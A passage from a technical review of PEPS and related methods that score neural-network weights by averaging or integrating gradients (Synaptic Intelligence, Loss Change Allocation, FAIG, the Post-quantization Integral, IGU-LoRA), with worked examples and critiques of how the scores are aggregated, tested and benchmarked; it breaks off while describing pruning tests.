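Suppose $w$ and $v$ each vary uniformly and independently by up to 0.5 in either direction. Around $w = 1$ and $v = 2$, the output at $x = 3$ ranges from 2.25 to 11.25. Around $w = 10$ and $v = 0.2$, it ranges from $-9.45$ to 22.05. The two trained networks compute the same function, but their neighbourhoods are very different.

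This also affects the PEPS measures that ignore the size of the gradient. The gradient of $w$ has the sign of $v$, which is always positive in the first neighbourhood, so the consistency of $w$ is 1. In the second, $v$ is negative in 30 per cent of the samples, so the consistency is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, although the function being explained hasn't changed.

Moving each weight by a percentage of its own value solves this. If $w$ and $v$ vary by up to 50 per cent, the output ranges from 1.5 to 13.5 around either network, and each function sampled around one network has a match around the other. Bykov and colleagues use this kind of noise in NoiseGrad, but to explain pixels. Combining it with gradient times weight would give an average that rescaling doesn't change. However, a weight of exactly zero would never move and would always get a score of zero.

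## What other methods integrate or average gradients over weights?

PEPS averages gradients over a ball around the trained network. The ball has no starting point, so there is no change in output for the scores to add up to. Other methods restore this property, called completeness, by integrating parameter gradients along a line from one network to another. Most of these methods were designed for practical purposes, such as compressing a network or stopping it from forgetting, and their scores are rarely presented as explanations.

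### One formula, two endpoints and a path

Suppose the parameters move from $\theta^A$ to $\theta^B$ along some path $\theta(t)$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1, while the inputs stay fixed. If $L$ is the loss, the argument that gave IG its completeness also gives

$$L(\theta^B) - L(\theta^A) = \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\big(\theta(t)\big)\,\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}\,dt$$

Each term of the sum is one parameter's score, and a negative score means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. When the parameters move in a straight line, the formula is IG applied to parameters instead of pixels.

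The total depends only on the two endpoints, but the split between parameters depends on the path. Take a network $F = v w x$ with input 1 and target 4, and let the loss be half the squared error. At $w = v = 1$ the output is 1 and the loss is 4.5. At $w = v = 2$ the output is 4 and the loss is 0. Three paths between these networks divide the drop of 4.5 differently:

| Path | Score of $w$ | Score of $v$ |
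|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $-2.25$ | $-2.25$ |
| $w$ moves first | $-2.5$ | $-2$ |
| $v$ moves first | $-2$ | $-2.5$ |

The methods below differ mainly in which two networks they compare and how they get from one to the other.

### Along the path of training

Training moves the parameters from one setting to another, so it already supplies a path. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used it to help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Like Elastic Weight Consolidation, their method penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. It scores every weight and bias with the integral above, but reverses the sign:

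$$\omega_j = -\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}\,dt$$

At every training step, the program multiplies each parameter's gradient by its update and adds the product to a running sum. Training computes these gradients anyway, so the scores need no extra backward passes.

Zenke and colleagues set the penalty's strength by dividing $\omega_j$ by the squared distance the parameter moved during the task, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reason is clearest for a single parameter whose loss is a parabola with curvature $h$. If the parameter starts at a distance $d$ from the minimum and training moves it to the minimum, the loss falls by $\frac{1}{2}hd^2$, and dividing by $d^2$ leaves $h/2$. This result doesn't depend on the starting point, and it measures how steeply the loss would rise if a later task moved the parameter away. When parameters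 interact, the same result holds on average over random starting points if the loss is quadratic.

Unlike the empirical Fisher value, the running sum still reflects the curvature when a network fits its training data perfectly, because the gradients were not zero on the way to the minimum. In a real network, the curvature changes during training, so the sum reflects it less closely.

The running sum is also less accurate than the formula, because training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that under plain gradient descent, the score is the sum of a weight's squared updates (up to a constant factor). Squares are never negative, so noise in the gradients adds to the score. Suppose a weight has no effect on the average loss, but its gradient on each batch is randomly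 1 or $-1$. With a learning rate of 0.01, every step adds 0.01 to its score, which reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are usually too high, and weaken the penalty to compensate.

In one of their tests, a network learned to distinguish five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. Without the penalty, its accuracy on the first two pairs fell to chance after it had seen all ten digits, but with the penalty it declined only slightly. On ten tasks that each scrambled the pixels differently, the method did about as well as Elastic Weight Consolidation. As in van de Ven's experiment, they did not compare the method with an equal penalty on every weight.

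*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) still uses the method. Its program multiplies the gradient of the loss on the data by each parameter's actual movement. Penalties and a cap on gradient size also affect that movement, but the calculation is still valid because the formula holds whatever made the parameters move.

In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the same integral to study training, and called the method Loss Change Allocation. They computed the gradient over the whole training set at every step to avoid batch noise. Because the loss curves between steps, they also computed the gradient at the halfway point, and at further points where necessary, until the scores matched the actual change in loss to within 0.001 per step. The error over a whole run stayed below 1 per cent. These calculations make the method much slower than ordinary training,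 and they tested it only on small image classifiers.

On average, 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters with a nonzero score helped lower the loss at any given step. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the figure was 50.7 per cent, and its weights reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. A weight's total score is therefore the net of many gains and losses, and it could probably change a good deal if training took a slightly different path.

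This network's first and last layers had positive total scores over training, meaning that the changes to their parameters had raised the loss. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network finished training with a lower loss.

The frozen layer also shows a limit of these scores. Its weights never change, so they all score 0. But every output of the network passes through them, so setting them to zero would leave the network unable to classify anything. The integral along the training path measures the effect of a weight's change during training, which can be zero even when the network relies on that weight.

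On the other hand, rescaling affects these scores less than it affects the mean gradient. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones along the entire path, the changes in each weight's movement and gradient cancel, so its score stays the same. But training from a rescaled starting point would normally follow a different path, so the scores from two actual runs could still differ.

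The loss in the formula can differ from the one that training minimises. In *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Wiewel and Yang (2019) trained a small network on one task and then on another. They integrated the gradient of the first task's loss along the path of the second round of training, so the scores show how much each parameter contributed to the forgetting. They summed the scores by layer and found that fully connected layers contributed more than convolutional layers did, whether the second task brought a new dataset, scrambled pixels or new classes. With new classes, the last layers contributed most. They warn that the results depend heavily on the architecture, the optimiser and the initial weights.

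### From a baseline network to a target network

A randomly initialised network can't do anything useful, so comparing a trained network with it mixes together everything the trained network has learned. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a baseline that isolates one ability. Super-resolution means enlarging a picture and filling in plausible detail, and it is called blind when the picture may also have unknown blur or noise. The baseline is a network trained to enlarge clean pictures, and the target is the same network after fine-tuning to remove blur and noise as well.

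They say a good baseline should lack the ability in question, still produce a picture with the same content, and lie close to the target in weight space. A network with all its weights set to zero meets only the first requirement.

Their method, FAIG, follows the straight line between the two networks in 100 steps and computes the gradient of the squared error at each step. This gives every parameter a score for every picture. To find the weights that specifically remove blur, Xie and colleagues average the absolute scores over blurry pictures and subtract the same average for noisy ones. The final scores no longer add up to a change in loss, because the method discards the signs and combines scores from two kinds of picture.

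The FAIG paper tested the scores by resetting the highest-ranked 1 per cent of filters (each a single small grid of weights) to their baseline values and measuring how much the edges in the output pictures changed. It compared FAIG with three other ways of choosing filters, including a version of internal influence, which averages the filters' gradients along a path of inputs while the weights stay fixed.

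| Basis for choosing filters | Change for blurry pictures (thousandths) | Change for noisy pictures (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| FAIG | 6.68 | 6.62 |
| Internal influence | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Largest change in weight | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The filters that fine-tuning had changed most mattered very little, so the gradient adds a lot of information to the displacement. Removing the deblurring filters also left the ability to remove noise largely intact. This is good evidence for FAIG, at least for groups of filters, and the test suits the method because it makes the same change that the scores describe. But internal influence achieved almost two-thirds of the effect without varying the weights.

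In a second test, Xie and colleagues returned to the baseline network and trained only the chosen 1 per cent of filters to remove blur. Picture quality reached 28.05 decibels when FAIG chose the filters and 27.03 when they were chosen at random, compared with 29.20 when all the weights could change. Choosing by internal influence or by change in weight did worse than random choice, at 26.47 and 26.76 decibels. The researchers suspect that the positions of the filters chosen by these two methods hinder retraining, but leave the question open.

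Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, use FAIG in networks that learn one kind of image repair after another. Their baseline network reproduces its input, and their target network has been trained on the new task for 1,000 steps. They divide the line between the two networks into 50 steps, select the layers with the highest scores, and then select the best filters within those layers. The method generates new weights for the chosen filters and keeps the rest of the network frozen.

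They report that on six repair tasks the method effectively avoids forgetting. It also outperforms methods similar to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a compact update to a layer's weights, while adding about a tenth as many parameters. The lack of forgetting is little evidence of how good the scores are, because the method stores each task's filters separately instead of overwriting the old ones. The smaller number of added parameters is more relevant, but it also depends on how the method generates the new filters.

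### From full-precision weights to rounded ones

A network can also be compared with its compressed version. TACQ, the compression method by Xiao and colleagues, uses a single gradient at a weight's trained value to estimate the damage from rounding that weight. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such local estimates predict the total change in loss.

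Rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to 4 bits each raised its loss by 0.100. Multiplying each weight's gradient by its rounding error and adding up the products predicts a rise of only 0.0009. Rounding one layer at a time always raised the loss, but the gradient predicted a fall for 8 of the 16 layers.

Hu and colleagues also moved the weights only part of the way to their rounded values:

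| Fraction of the way | Change predicted by the gradient (millionths) | Actual change (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 892 | 100,000 |

The gradient is accurate for tiny movements of the weights, but it misses half the change in loss at a hundredth of the distance. The loss is almost flat near a minimum, so most of the increase in loss comes from the slope growing as the weights move away.

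An estimate that includes curvature should capture this, but theirs still fell far short. Hu and colleagues conclude that rounding takes the weights beyond the region where a slope and a curvature can describe the loss, but their measurements suggest a different explanation. If we subtract the gradient's prediction from the actual change and divide by the square of the fraction of the distance moved toward the rounded weights, we get about 0.09 at fractions of 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.10 for the full distance. This value would be constant on a parabola, so the loss is close to a parabola all the way to the rounded weights.

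The main fault therefore seems to be their measure of curvature. They estimate curvature from squared gradients, and the estimate contributes $-0.00006$ to the prediction when it should contribute about 0.09. This may be because they square the gradient of a whole text sample, after the gradients of its individual words have partly cancelled.

The Post-quantization Integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the original weights to the rounded ones. Dividing the line into 4 intervals gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.1042, and 32 intervals give 0.1026. The actual rise on the same text was 0.1024. The 4-interval estimate is within 2 per cent of this, so the integral can be accurate with few intervals when the loss curves this smoothly.

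However, Hu and colleagues score each weight by the absolute value of its average gradient. They worry that positive and negative effects that cancel on the sample text might not cancel on other text. Multiplying these scores by the sizes of the rounding errors gives an upper bound on the change in loss. The close match above must therefore come from the signed version, unless nearly all the weights happened to push the loss in the same direction.

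Their formula for computing the score also differs from their definition, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging. If a weight's gradient is $-3$ for half of the line and 3 for the other half, the definition gives 0 and the formula gives 3.

The integral needs the rounded network as its endpoint, so it can't guide the first round of compression. Hu and colleagues therefore round the network with another method, then use their scores to choose which weights to restore to higher precision. At best, this lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by 2.66 points on Llama 3.2 1B. As with TACQ, that result is for a complete compression system, not the scores alone.

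### During fine-tuning

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and adds an update $\Delta W$, which is the product of two narrow matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how much a layer can change. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IGU-LoRA*, use path integrals to decide which layers should get a higher rank. Their score for one entry $w_{ij}$ of the update is

$$s(w_{ij}) = \left| w_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\alpha\, \Delta W)}{\partial w_{ij}}\, d\alpha \right|$$

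The baseline that Cui and colleagues describe as zero is the original pretrained model, because only the update is zero at $\alpha = 0$. Their score, like FAIG's, is therefore about what fine-tuning changed.

Computing the gradient at many points for every batch would take too long. Instead, the method draws one random point on the line for each batch, combines the gradient there with the gradients at both ends, and averages the results over many batches. With $g(\alpha)$ for the gradient at position $\alpha$ and $N$ for the number of intervals, the formula for one batch is

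$$\frac{|w_{ij}|}{2N}\,\big|\,g(0) + 2g(\alpha) + g(1)\,\big|$$

As printed, the formula does not estimate the integral. It comes from a rule that adds up the gradients at all $N - 1$ points between the ends, but it uses only one of them and doesn't scale it up. If the gradient has the same value $g$ everywhere, the correct score is $|w_{ij}\, g|$, but the formula gives $2/N$ times that, or a tenth when $N$ is 20. Averaging over more batches doesn't correct this error. Cui and colleagues state an error bound that would shrink to zero in this case as the number of batches grows, so the bound can't be right for this formula.

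The wrong scale is mostly harmless because the method later smooths each score over time and divides it by its typical fluctuation, which cancels any factor shared by all the scores. But the division also removes the size of a weight's effect from the final score. A weight with a smoothed score of 1 and a fluctuation of 0.1 gets a final score of 10, and so does one with a smoothed score of 0.001 and a fluctuation of 0.0001.

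Cui and colleagues report better accuracy than standard LoRA and two of its variants on several language models, up to Llama-3-8B, with the same number of trainable parameters. They also report that both the integral and the adjustment for fluctuation contribute to the gain. These results support using the scores, averaged over many weights, to allocate rank.

### Averaging over weights to explain inputs

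Bykov and colleagues' NoiseGrad and FusionGrad average over noisy weights, but they score pixels rather than weights. If FusionGrad took the gradient with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, it would give the PEPS mean gradient with a different choice of noise.

Bykov and colleagues give a reason for varying the weights, which PEPS lacks. They treat the trained network as one of many that could plausibly have produced the training data, and average explanations over the distribution of such networks, called the posterior in Bayesian statistics. A network sampled from the posterior should still be able to do the task, which would rule out a radius of 10,000.

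Their percentage noise is only a rough substitute for the posterior, which would let a weight vary widely if the data barely constrain it. They also suspect that noise helps by moving the boundary between two classes closer to the picture, which makes the gradients there more informative.

They found ten noisy copies sufficient. On digits pasted onto photographs, they measured the proportion of the highest-scoring pixels that lay on the digit. It was 0.73 for plain gradients, 0.83 for NoiseGrad and 0.84 for FusionGrad. But SmoothGrad, which adds noise only to the picture, also reached 0.83, so varying the weights added little on this measure.

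Some later methods are also described as exploring a model's parameters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their earlier method, AttEXplore, this way in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*. AttEXplore integrates gradients along a path of adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead a network. They chose alterations that also tend to mislead other networks. The method still scores pixels rather than parameters.

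### Was PEPS the first?

Payne and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, PEPS is the first method that "actually utilizes the gradient landscape of the parameter space" to explain each weight and bias. Their survey of related work covers IG, neuron scores and methods based on removing neurons, but no line integrals through weight space.

The claim is wrong as stated, because Synaptic Intelligence scored every weight and bias in 2017 using gradients from all the parameter settings a network passes through during training. Loss Change Allocation did this more accurately in 2019. One could reply that these methods were meant to preserve performance on old tasks or to study training, not to explain a finished network.

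That reply doesn't work for FAIG. Xie and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, derive it from IG, and compute a score for each parameter before they select filters. They also object, much as Payne and colleagues did three years later, that conductance and internal influence can't attribute a network's function to its weights because they use a path through input space. FAIG even averages over a product space, since it evaluates every image in the dataset on all 100 networks along the line.

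A narrower claim may still be true: none of these earlier methods scores a weight by averaging its gradient over a neighbourhood in all directions around the trained network. FusionGrad samples such a neighbourhood but scores pixels, and the line-integral methods all require a second network.

### What each score is relative to

We can see how much the second network matters by scoring the same weight in several ways. Let the network be $F = \theta x$, with a trained weight of 2 and one training example whose input is 1 and target is 2. The loss is half the squared error, so it is 0 at the trained weight. The other values of $\theta$ are made up for illustration:

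| Method | What the trained weight is compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Change Allocation | Its value before training, 0.5 | $-1.125$ |
| Synaptic Intelligence | The same value, after dividing by the squared movement | 0.5 |
| FAIG or IGU-LoRA, before later adjustments | Its value in a baseline or pretrained network, 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Post-quantization Integral, times the rounding error | Its rounded value, 2.3 | 0.045 |
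| PEPS mean gradient of the output | Values spread evenly on both sides of 2 | 1 |
| PEPS mean gradient of the loss | The same values | 0 |

These numbers are consistent with each other. Moving this weight during training lowered the loss by 1.125, and rounding the weight would raise the loss by 0.045. On a straight path, a weight that has the same value in both networks always gets a score of 0, even if the trained network depends on it heavily. A low score in FAIG can therefore mean that a weight has the same function in both networks.

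The PEPS score of 1 is a rate, the change in output per unit of weight, so it isn't directly comparable with the amounts of loss above it. It doesn't require the weight to differ from an earlier or rounded value, so it can be large even for a weight that training never moved. But without a second network, a score can't be checked with a swap like the one Xie and colleagues made. Payne and colleagues test their scores by setting weights to zero, which is a different comparison from the one their average is based on.

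## How are the scores of different weights, layers and models read and compared?

PEPS gives ResNet-18 about 11 million scores, one for each weight and bias. A single score, such as the 2.67 for $w$ in the one-neuron network, means little on its own. To find the weights that matter most, a user has to compare scores and often combine them into one score for a filter or a layer.

### Sign and size

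The mean gradient, stability and consistency can be negative, but gradient variance cannot. An unsigned reading ignores the minus signs and shows only how sensitive the output is to a weight, so scores of 2.67 and $-2.67$ tie. A signed reading puts those scores at opposite ends of the ranking and also shows the direction of the effect.

A positive mean gradient means that raising the weight raises $F$, even when the weight currently lowers $F$. For example, if $F = \theta x$ with $\theta = -0.5$ and $x = 2$, the gradient for $\theta$ is 2, so the score is positive. But the output is $-1$, and setting the weight to zero would raise it to 0. If $F$ is the loss, a positive score means that raising the weight makes the predictions worse.

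Payne and colleagues developed displays for both the unsigned and signed readings of pixel attributions. Both versions first clip extreme values. The unsigned version then scales the absolute values to between 0 and 1, so large attributions look bright and small ones dark. The signed version starts from a uniform grey image, brightens it where attributions are positive and darkens it where they are negative. Both versions keep the colour channels separate, and Payne and colleagues recommend using the two versions together.

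Payne and colleagues contrast this with the usual displays of IG and Expected Gradients, which take absolute values, merge the colour channels, clip, rescale and finally multiply the result by the original picture. Taking absolute values, merging channels, clipping and multiplying all lose information, and multiplying also mixes in the picture's brightness. A pixel with an attribution of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.1 ends up at 0.08, while one with an attribution of 0.2 and a brightness of 0.9 ends up at 0.18, so the less important pixel looks more important. They show that multiplying a made-up test pattern by a photograph makes the pattern hard to recognise. They accept laying attributions over a picture only as a mask, and only with caution.

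This is a good argument about heat maps, but it doesn't apply to weights. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the weight estimates the effect of removing the weight, and the result isn't viewed as an image.

### From weights to filters and whole models

Payne and colleagues score a group of parameters, such as a filter, by averaging the scores of its members, and they score a model by averaging the scores of its groups. They warn that positive and negative scores can cancel. If a filter has two weights with scores of 3 and $-3$, its score is 0, the same as for a filter that has no effect.

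If two weights have scores of 3 and −3, the average is 0. This correctly reflects that the output doesn't change if both weights rise by the same small amount, but it is useless as a measure of importance, since changing either weight alone does affect the output. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, but it would also give 3 if both scores were positive, so it can't distinguish weights that push the output in the same direction from weights that push it in opposite directions.

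Payne and colleagues suggest other ways of combining scores, without naming any, or treating the whole filter as a single entity when computing each measure. The second option can change stability and consistency, because the cosine is no longer just a comparison of signs. Suppose a sample moves a filter's two weights by 0.3 and 0.4, and their gradients there are 3 and $-3$. Scored separately, the weights have cosines of 1 and $-1$, which average to 0. Scored together, they have a cosine of

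$$\frac{0.3 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-3)}{0.5 \times 4.24} = -0.14$$

In a filter with 4,608 weights, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.015, positive or negative. Scores for whole filters may therefore lie very close to 0, and telling them apart could take many samples.

The mean gradient of a whole filter still has one number per weight, so the user has to summarise these numbers somehow. Positive and negative scores don't cancel in the Euclidean norm, which is 4.24 for the scores 3 and $-3$.

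Averaging in two stages also gives some weights more influence than others. If each parameter in a group of 2 has a score of 5 and each parameter in a group of 1,000 has a score of 1, the model's score is 3, although the average over all 1,002 parameters is about 1.01. In ResNet-18, a 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights and one over 512 channels has 4,608. With filters as the groups, a weight in the smaller filter counts eight times as much toward the model's score.

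### Layers on different scales

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin et al., 2021) introduces parameter saliency, a method for finding the filters responsible for a wrong prediction. It takes the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter on a single image, then averages these values within each filter, so positive and negative gradients don't cancel.

In a ResNet-50, filters in early layers had higher average scores over the ImageNet validation images than filters in later layers. A ranking of raw scores would therefore mostly reflect a filter's position in the network, which need not mean that early filters are more important. A likely reason for the difference is that early layers apply each weight at more positions in the image, and the weight's gradient sums the contributions from all of them. Rescaling a neuron also changes gradients without changing what the network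 computes.

Levin and colleagues make filters with different typical scores comparable by subtracting each filter's average score over a set of pictures and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose one filter usually scores 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and another usually scores 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a misclassified picture they score 12 and 0.9. The first filter has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher standardised score, 4 compared with 1. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023) describes the standardised score as a measure of how much a filter contributes to the misclassification.

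Standardising finds the filters that have an unusually large effect on this picture, rather than those that simply have a large effect. This is useful for explaining one error, but it doesn't work directly for PEPS, which averages over the whole training set, because subtracting each weight's average over the same pictures would make every mean gradient 0. Standardising could work for scores on a single class, which we could compare with the same weight's scores on all classes. For scores on the whole training set, the simplest solution is to rank weights only against others in their layer.

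### Does training show in the scores?

Payne and colleagues compared the scores of trained and randomly initialised networks to see whether training affects them. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on the others, and also included the CIFAR-10 network after 10 epochs. For each network they sampled 10 pictures and 20 parameter settings, which gives 200 gradients per parameter, at locality radii of 1 and 10,000.

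They write that the distributions of all four measures depend strongly on training. Their comments on the individual histograms are more cautious:

| Measure | What the histogram counts | How clearly training shows, by their account |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | Parameters | They describe the shape, but no particular effect of training |
| Gradient variance | Filters | Hard to judge at radius 10,000 because of extreme values |
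| Stability | Parameters | Some effect for CIFAR-10 at radius 1, nothing else clear |
| Consistency | Parameters | A clear difference at both radii |

Consistency probably shows the difference most clearly because it uses the gradient at the centre, which training changes directly, as well as the sampled networks. If all the weights move together, a radius of 10,000 yields practically random networks whether or not the centre is trained, so measures based only on the sampled networks should be similar in both cases. If those measures do differ at this radius, one possible explanation is the running averages used in batch normalisation. Training changes these averages, but they are not trained parameters, so sampling may leave them unchanged.

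These histograms are weak evidence about the scores of single weights. Ten random pictures cover only six or seven of the ten classes on average. All the parameters of a network share the same few pictures and settings, so their millions of scores are not independent observations. Payne and colleagues don't test the differences statistically and leave that to future work. They also don't plot ordinary gradients for comparison. Training changes those too, and tends to make them smaller if $F$ is the loss, so a histogram could change shape even if averaging over parameter settings adds nothing.

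The histograms also leave out scores beyond the 0.9 quantile, which are about a tenth of the total, or roughly a million parameters per network. Someone looking for important weights would probably care most about these scores.

### Which curves should the scores follow?

Based on the histograms, Payne and colleagues suggest a Student's t-distribution for the mean gradient, a gamma distribution for gradient variance, and possibly beta distributions for stability and consistency. They did not fit any of these distributions to the data, but they claim to have derived the first two and propose building statistical tests on them.

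Student's t-distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, meaning that extreme values are more common. The argument for it is that the mean gradient is a sample mean, and that the gradients behind it are normally distributed. But the mean of independent normal values is itself normal. The t-distribution appears when we divide the error of a sample mean by an estimate of its typical size:

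$$t = \frac{\bar g - \mu}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean of $n$ gradients, $\mu$ is the true mean and $s$ is the sample standard deviation. PEPS reports $\bar g$ without dividing it by $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Another problem with the argument is that it concerns how one weight's score would vary if we repeated the sampling, while the histogram shows the scores of many different weights from one round of sampling. The scores of different weights have different means and variances, which alone can produce heavy tails. Suppose half of the weights have scores with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have scores with a standard deviation of 10, all normal and centred on 0. The standard deviation of the whole collection is 7.1, and about 1.65 per cent of scores lie more than three times that far from 0, compared with 0.27 per cent for a single normal distribution. If the reciprocals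 of the variances follow a gamma distribution, the mixture is exactly a t-distribution.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested both kinds of collection. They held the parameters of LeNet, a small image classifier, fixed and computed the gradient of the loss on many random batches of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. The network has 62,006 parameters. In one test they took a single batch and looked at the gradients of all the parameters. In the other they took a single parameter and looked at its gradients on all the batches. The figures show how often the data passed each test:

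| Collection of gradients | Network | Passed as normal | Passed as a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, one batch | Untrained | 0.3% | 81.8% |
| All parameters, one batch | Trained | 0% | 69.2% |
| One parameter, all batches | Untrained | 66.8% | 0% |
| One parameter, all batches | Trained | 56.6% | 0% |

Power laws and t-distributions both have very heavy tails. Xie, Tang and colleagues trace the heavy tails across parameters to the covariance of the gradients, not to the random choice of pictures. Their finding supports the explanation that weights differ in variance. It also lends some support to Payne and colleagues' assumption that a single weight's gradients are normal, but only for averages over 100 pictures. Gradients from smaller batches passed as normal less often, and PEPS uses gradients from single pictures. Heavy tails alone don't show that the distribution is a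 t-distribution, and cutting off a tenth of the scores removes much of the evidence that could.

The gamma argument has the same gap. If a weight's gradients are normal and independent, their sample variance follows a scaled chi-square distribution, which is a kind of gamma distribution, but this again describes repeated sampling of one weight. With 200 independent gradients, the estimated variance would typically be within about 10 per cent of the true one. If the 200 gradients were equivalent to only 10 independent ones, because there are only 10 pictures, the typical error would be about 47 per cent. Even errors that large can't explain why Payne and colleagues found so many extreme values among the parameters that they plotted filters instead, so either the true variances differ greatly between weights or the gradients are far from normal.

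Adding up the variances within a filter doesn't fix the argument, because a sum of independent gamma variables is generally gamma only if they share the same scale. A gamma curve may still fit the histogram well, but that would be because of how the network's true variances happen to be distributed.

Payne and colleagues' only argument for stability and consistency is that the scores lie between $-1$ and 1. A beta distribution also has a fixed range, but so do many other distributions. If each weight forms its own vector, every sample contributes 1, $-1$ or, if zero gradients count, 0. If no sample contributes 0, an average over 200 samples can take only 201 different values. Counting zeros would pull the score of a weight whose gradient is often zero toward 0, which could produce a spike that no beta curve fits.

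### How the measures did on pixels

The four measures have standard benchmark results only in their versions for inputs. Payne and colleagues tested these with Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022), on the CIFAR-10 test set with a ResNet-18. They used 100 sample points for each of their own measures. Here they call the average gradient over a ball around the image Local Expected Gradients.

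The three most useful tests are pixel flipping, faithfulness correlation and maximum sensitivity. The first two check whether removing higher-scoring pixels changes the output more. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the picture changes slightly. The Quantus documentation lists lower results as better for pixel flipping and maximum sensitivity, and higher results as better for faithfulness correlation, which ranges from $-1$ to 1.

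| Method | Radius | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | – | 0.231 | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| Feature permutation | – | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.20 |
| Local Expected Gradients | 1 | 0.245 | 0.022 | 1.13 |
| Local Expected Gradients | 1,000 | 0.237 | 0.018 | 1.34 |
| Gradient variance | 1 | 0.344 | 0.043 | 0.79 |
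| Gradient variance | 1,000 | 0.277 | 0.036 | 1.12 |
| Stability | 1 | 0.282 | 0.010 | 1.42 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.280 | $-0.005$ | 0.31 |

(Payne and colleagues print one arrow over both faithfulness tests to show which direction is better, but the two run in opposite directions.)

None of the new measures beat IG on any of these three tests. Feature permutation, which shuffles input values and records the change in output, did best on both faithfulness tests. That isn't surprising, since those tests also change pixels. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an explanation good, because a heat map that never changed would get a perfect sensitivity result. Deconvolution, an older method, had a maximum sensitivity of almost exactly 0 but the lowest faithfulness correlation of all, $-0.006$.

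The evaluation also seems to compare complexity scores computed from different numbers of values. Quantus's complexity score measures how widely an explanation spreads its scores over the picture, and lower means more concise. IG got 6.30, while local Expected Gradients and gradient variance at a radius of 1 got 7.59 and 7.41. The complexity score is an entropy, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of values in the explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 6.93 with one score per pixel and 8.03 with a separate score for each of the three colour channels. Payne and colleagues therefore probably kept the channels separate for their own measures and merged them for IG. If so, IG is 0.63 below its limit and gradient variance is 0.62 below its own, and most of the apparent difference disappears. Separate channels may also have affected the other tests.

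Hedström and colleagues caution that such results can depend heavily on a test's settings, including what replaces a removed pixel, and that there is usually no correct explanation to check against. The main limitation is that these tests keep the weights fixed and score only pixels, so the results don't show whether the same measures work for parameters.

### When two scores are comparable

Sarpong and Commey argue that input attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. PEPS scores need similar reporting, because several choices change a weight's score without changing the network.

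Two scores being compared should come from the same measure and the same output $F$. In the one-neuron network, the mean gradient of $w$ was 2.67 when $F$ was the network's output and 0.5 when $F$ was the loss. The scores should also use the same inputs, because a weight's effects on different inputs can cancel.

Scores should also be computed with the same radius and the same set of moving parameters. The score of $w$ was 3 at a small radius and 1.73 at a radius of 10. Even with equal radii, a comparison between two architectures may not be fair. ResNet-34 has roughly twice as many parameters as ResNet-18, so if all of each model's parameters move together within a ball of the same radius, each weight in ResNet-18 typically moves about 1.4 times as far as each weight in ResNet-34.

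Sample size matters most for unsigned scores, because noise makes them larger. Suppose a weight's gradients have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Its score will typically be about 3.2 away from 0 with 10 independent gradients, and about 0.3 away with 1,000. A histogram from a small sample can therefore look wider than one from a large sample, even for the same network.

Comparing two networks, such as one before and after training, works best with the same pictures and the same random displacements for both, so that their scores share part of the noise. Repeating the calculation with new samples would then show how much of the difference, or of a ranking of weights, remains.

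## Do the scores find the weights that matter when weights are removed?

A high PEPS score is useful only if the network's performance depends on the weight it is assigned to. Payne and colleagues check this by setting chosen weights and biases to zero (pruning) and measuring how much worse the network performs.

### Removing the highest-scoring weights first

The test compares removing parameters from the highest score to the lowest with removing the same number at random. High scores mark important parameters if performance falls faster under the ranked order, and unimportant ones if it falls more slowly.

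Payne and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, and a pretrained ResNet-34 for ImageNet. They removed the same proportion of weights and biases from every layer except the output layer. They computed the scores from 32 images and 32 parameter settings, at three locality radii chosen from a wide range.

They measured performance on test pictures by the F1 score, which for one class is

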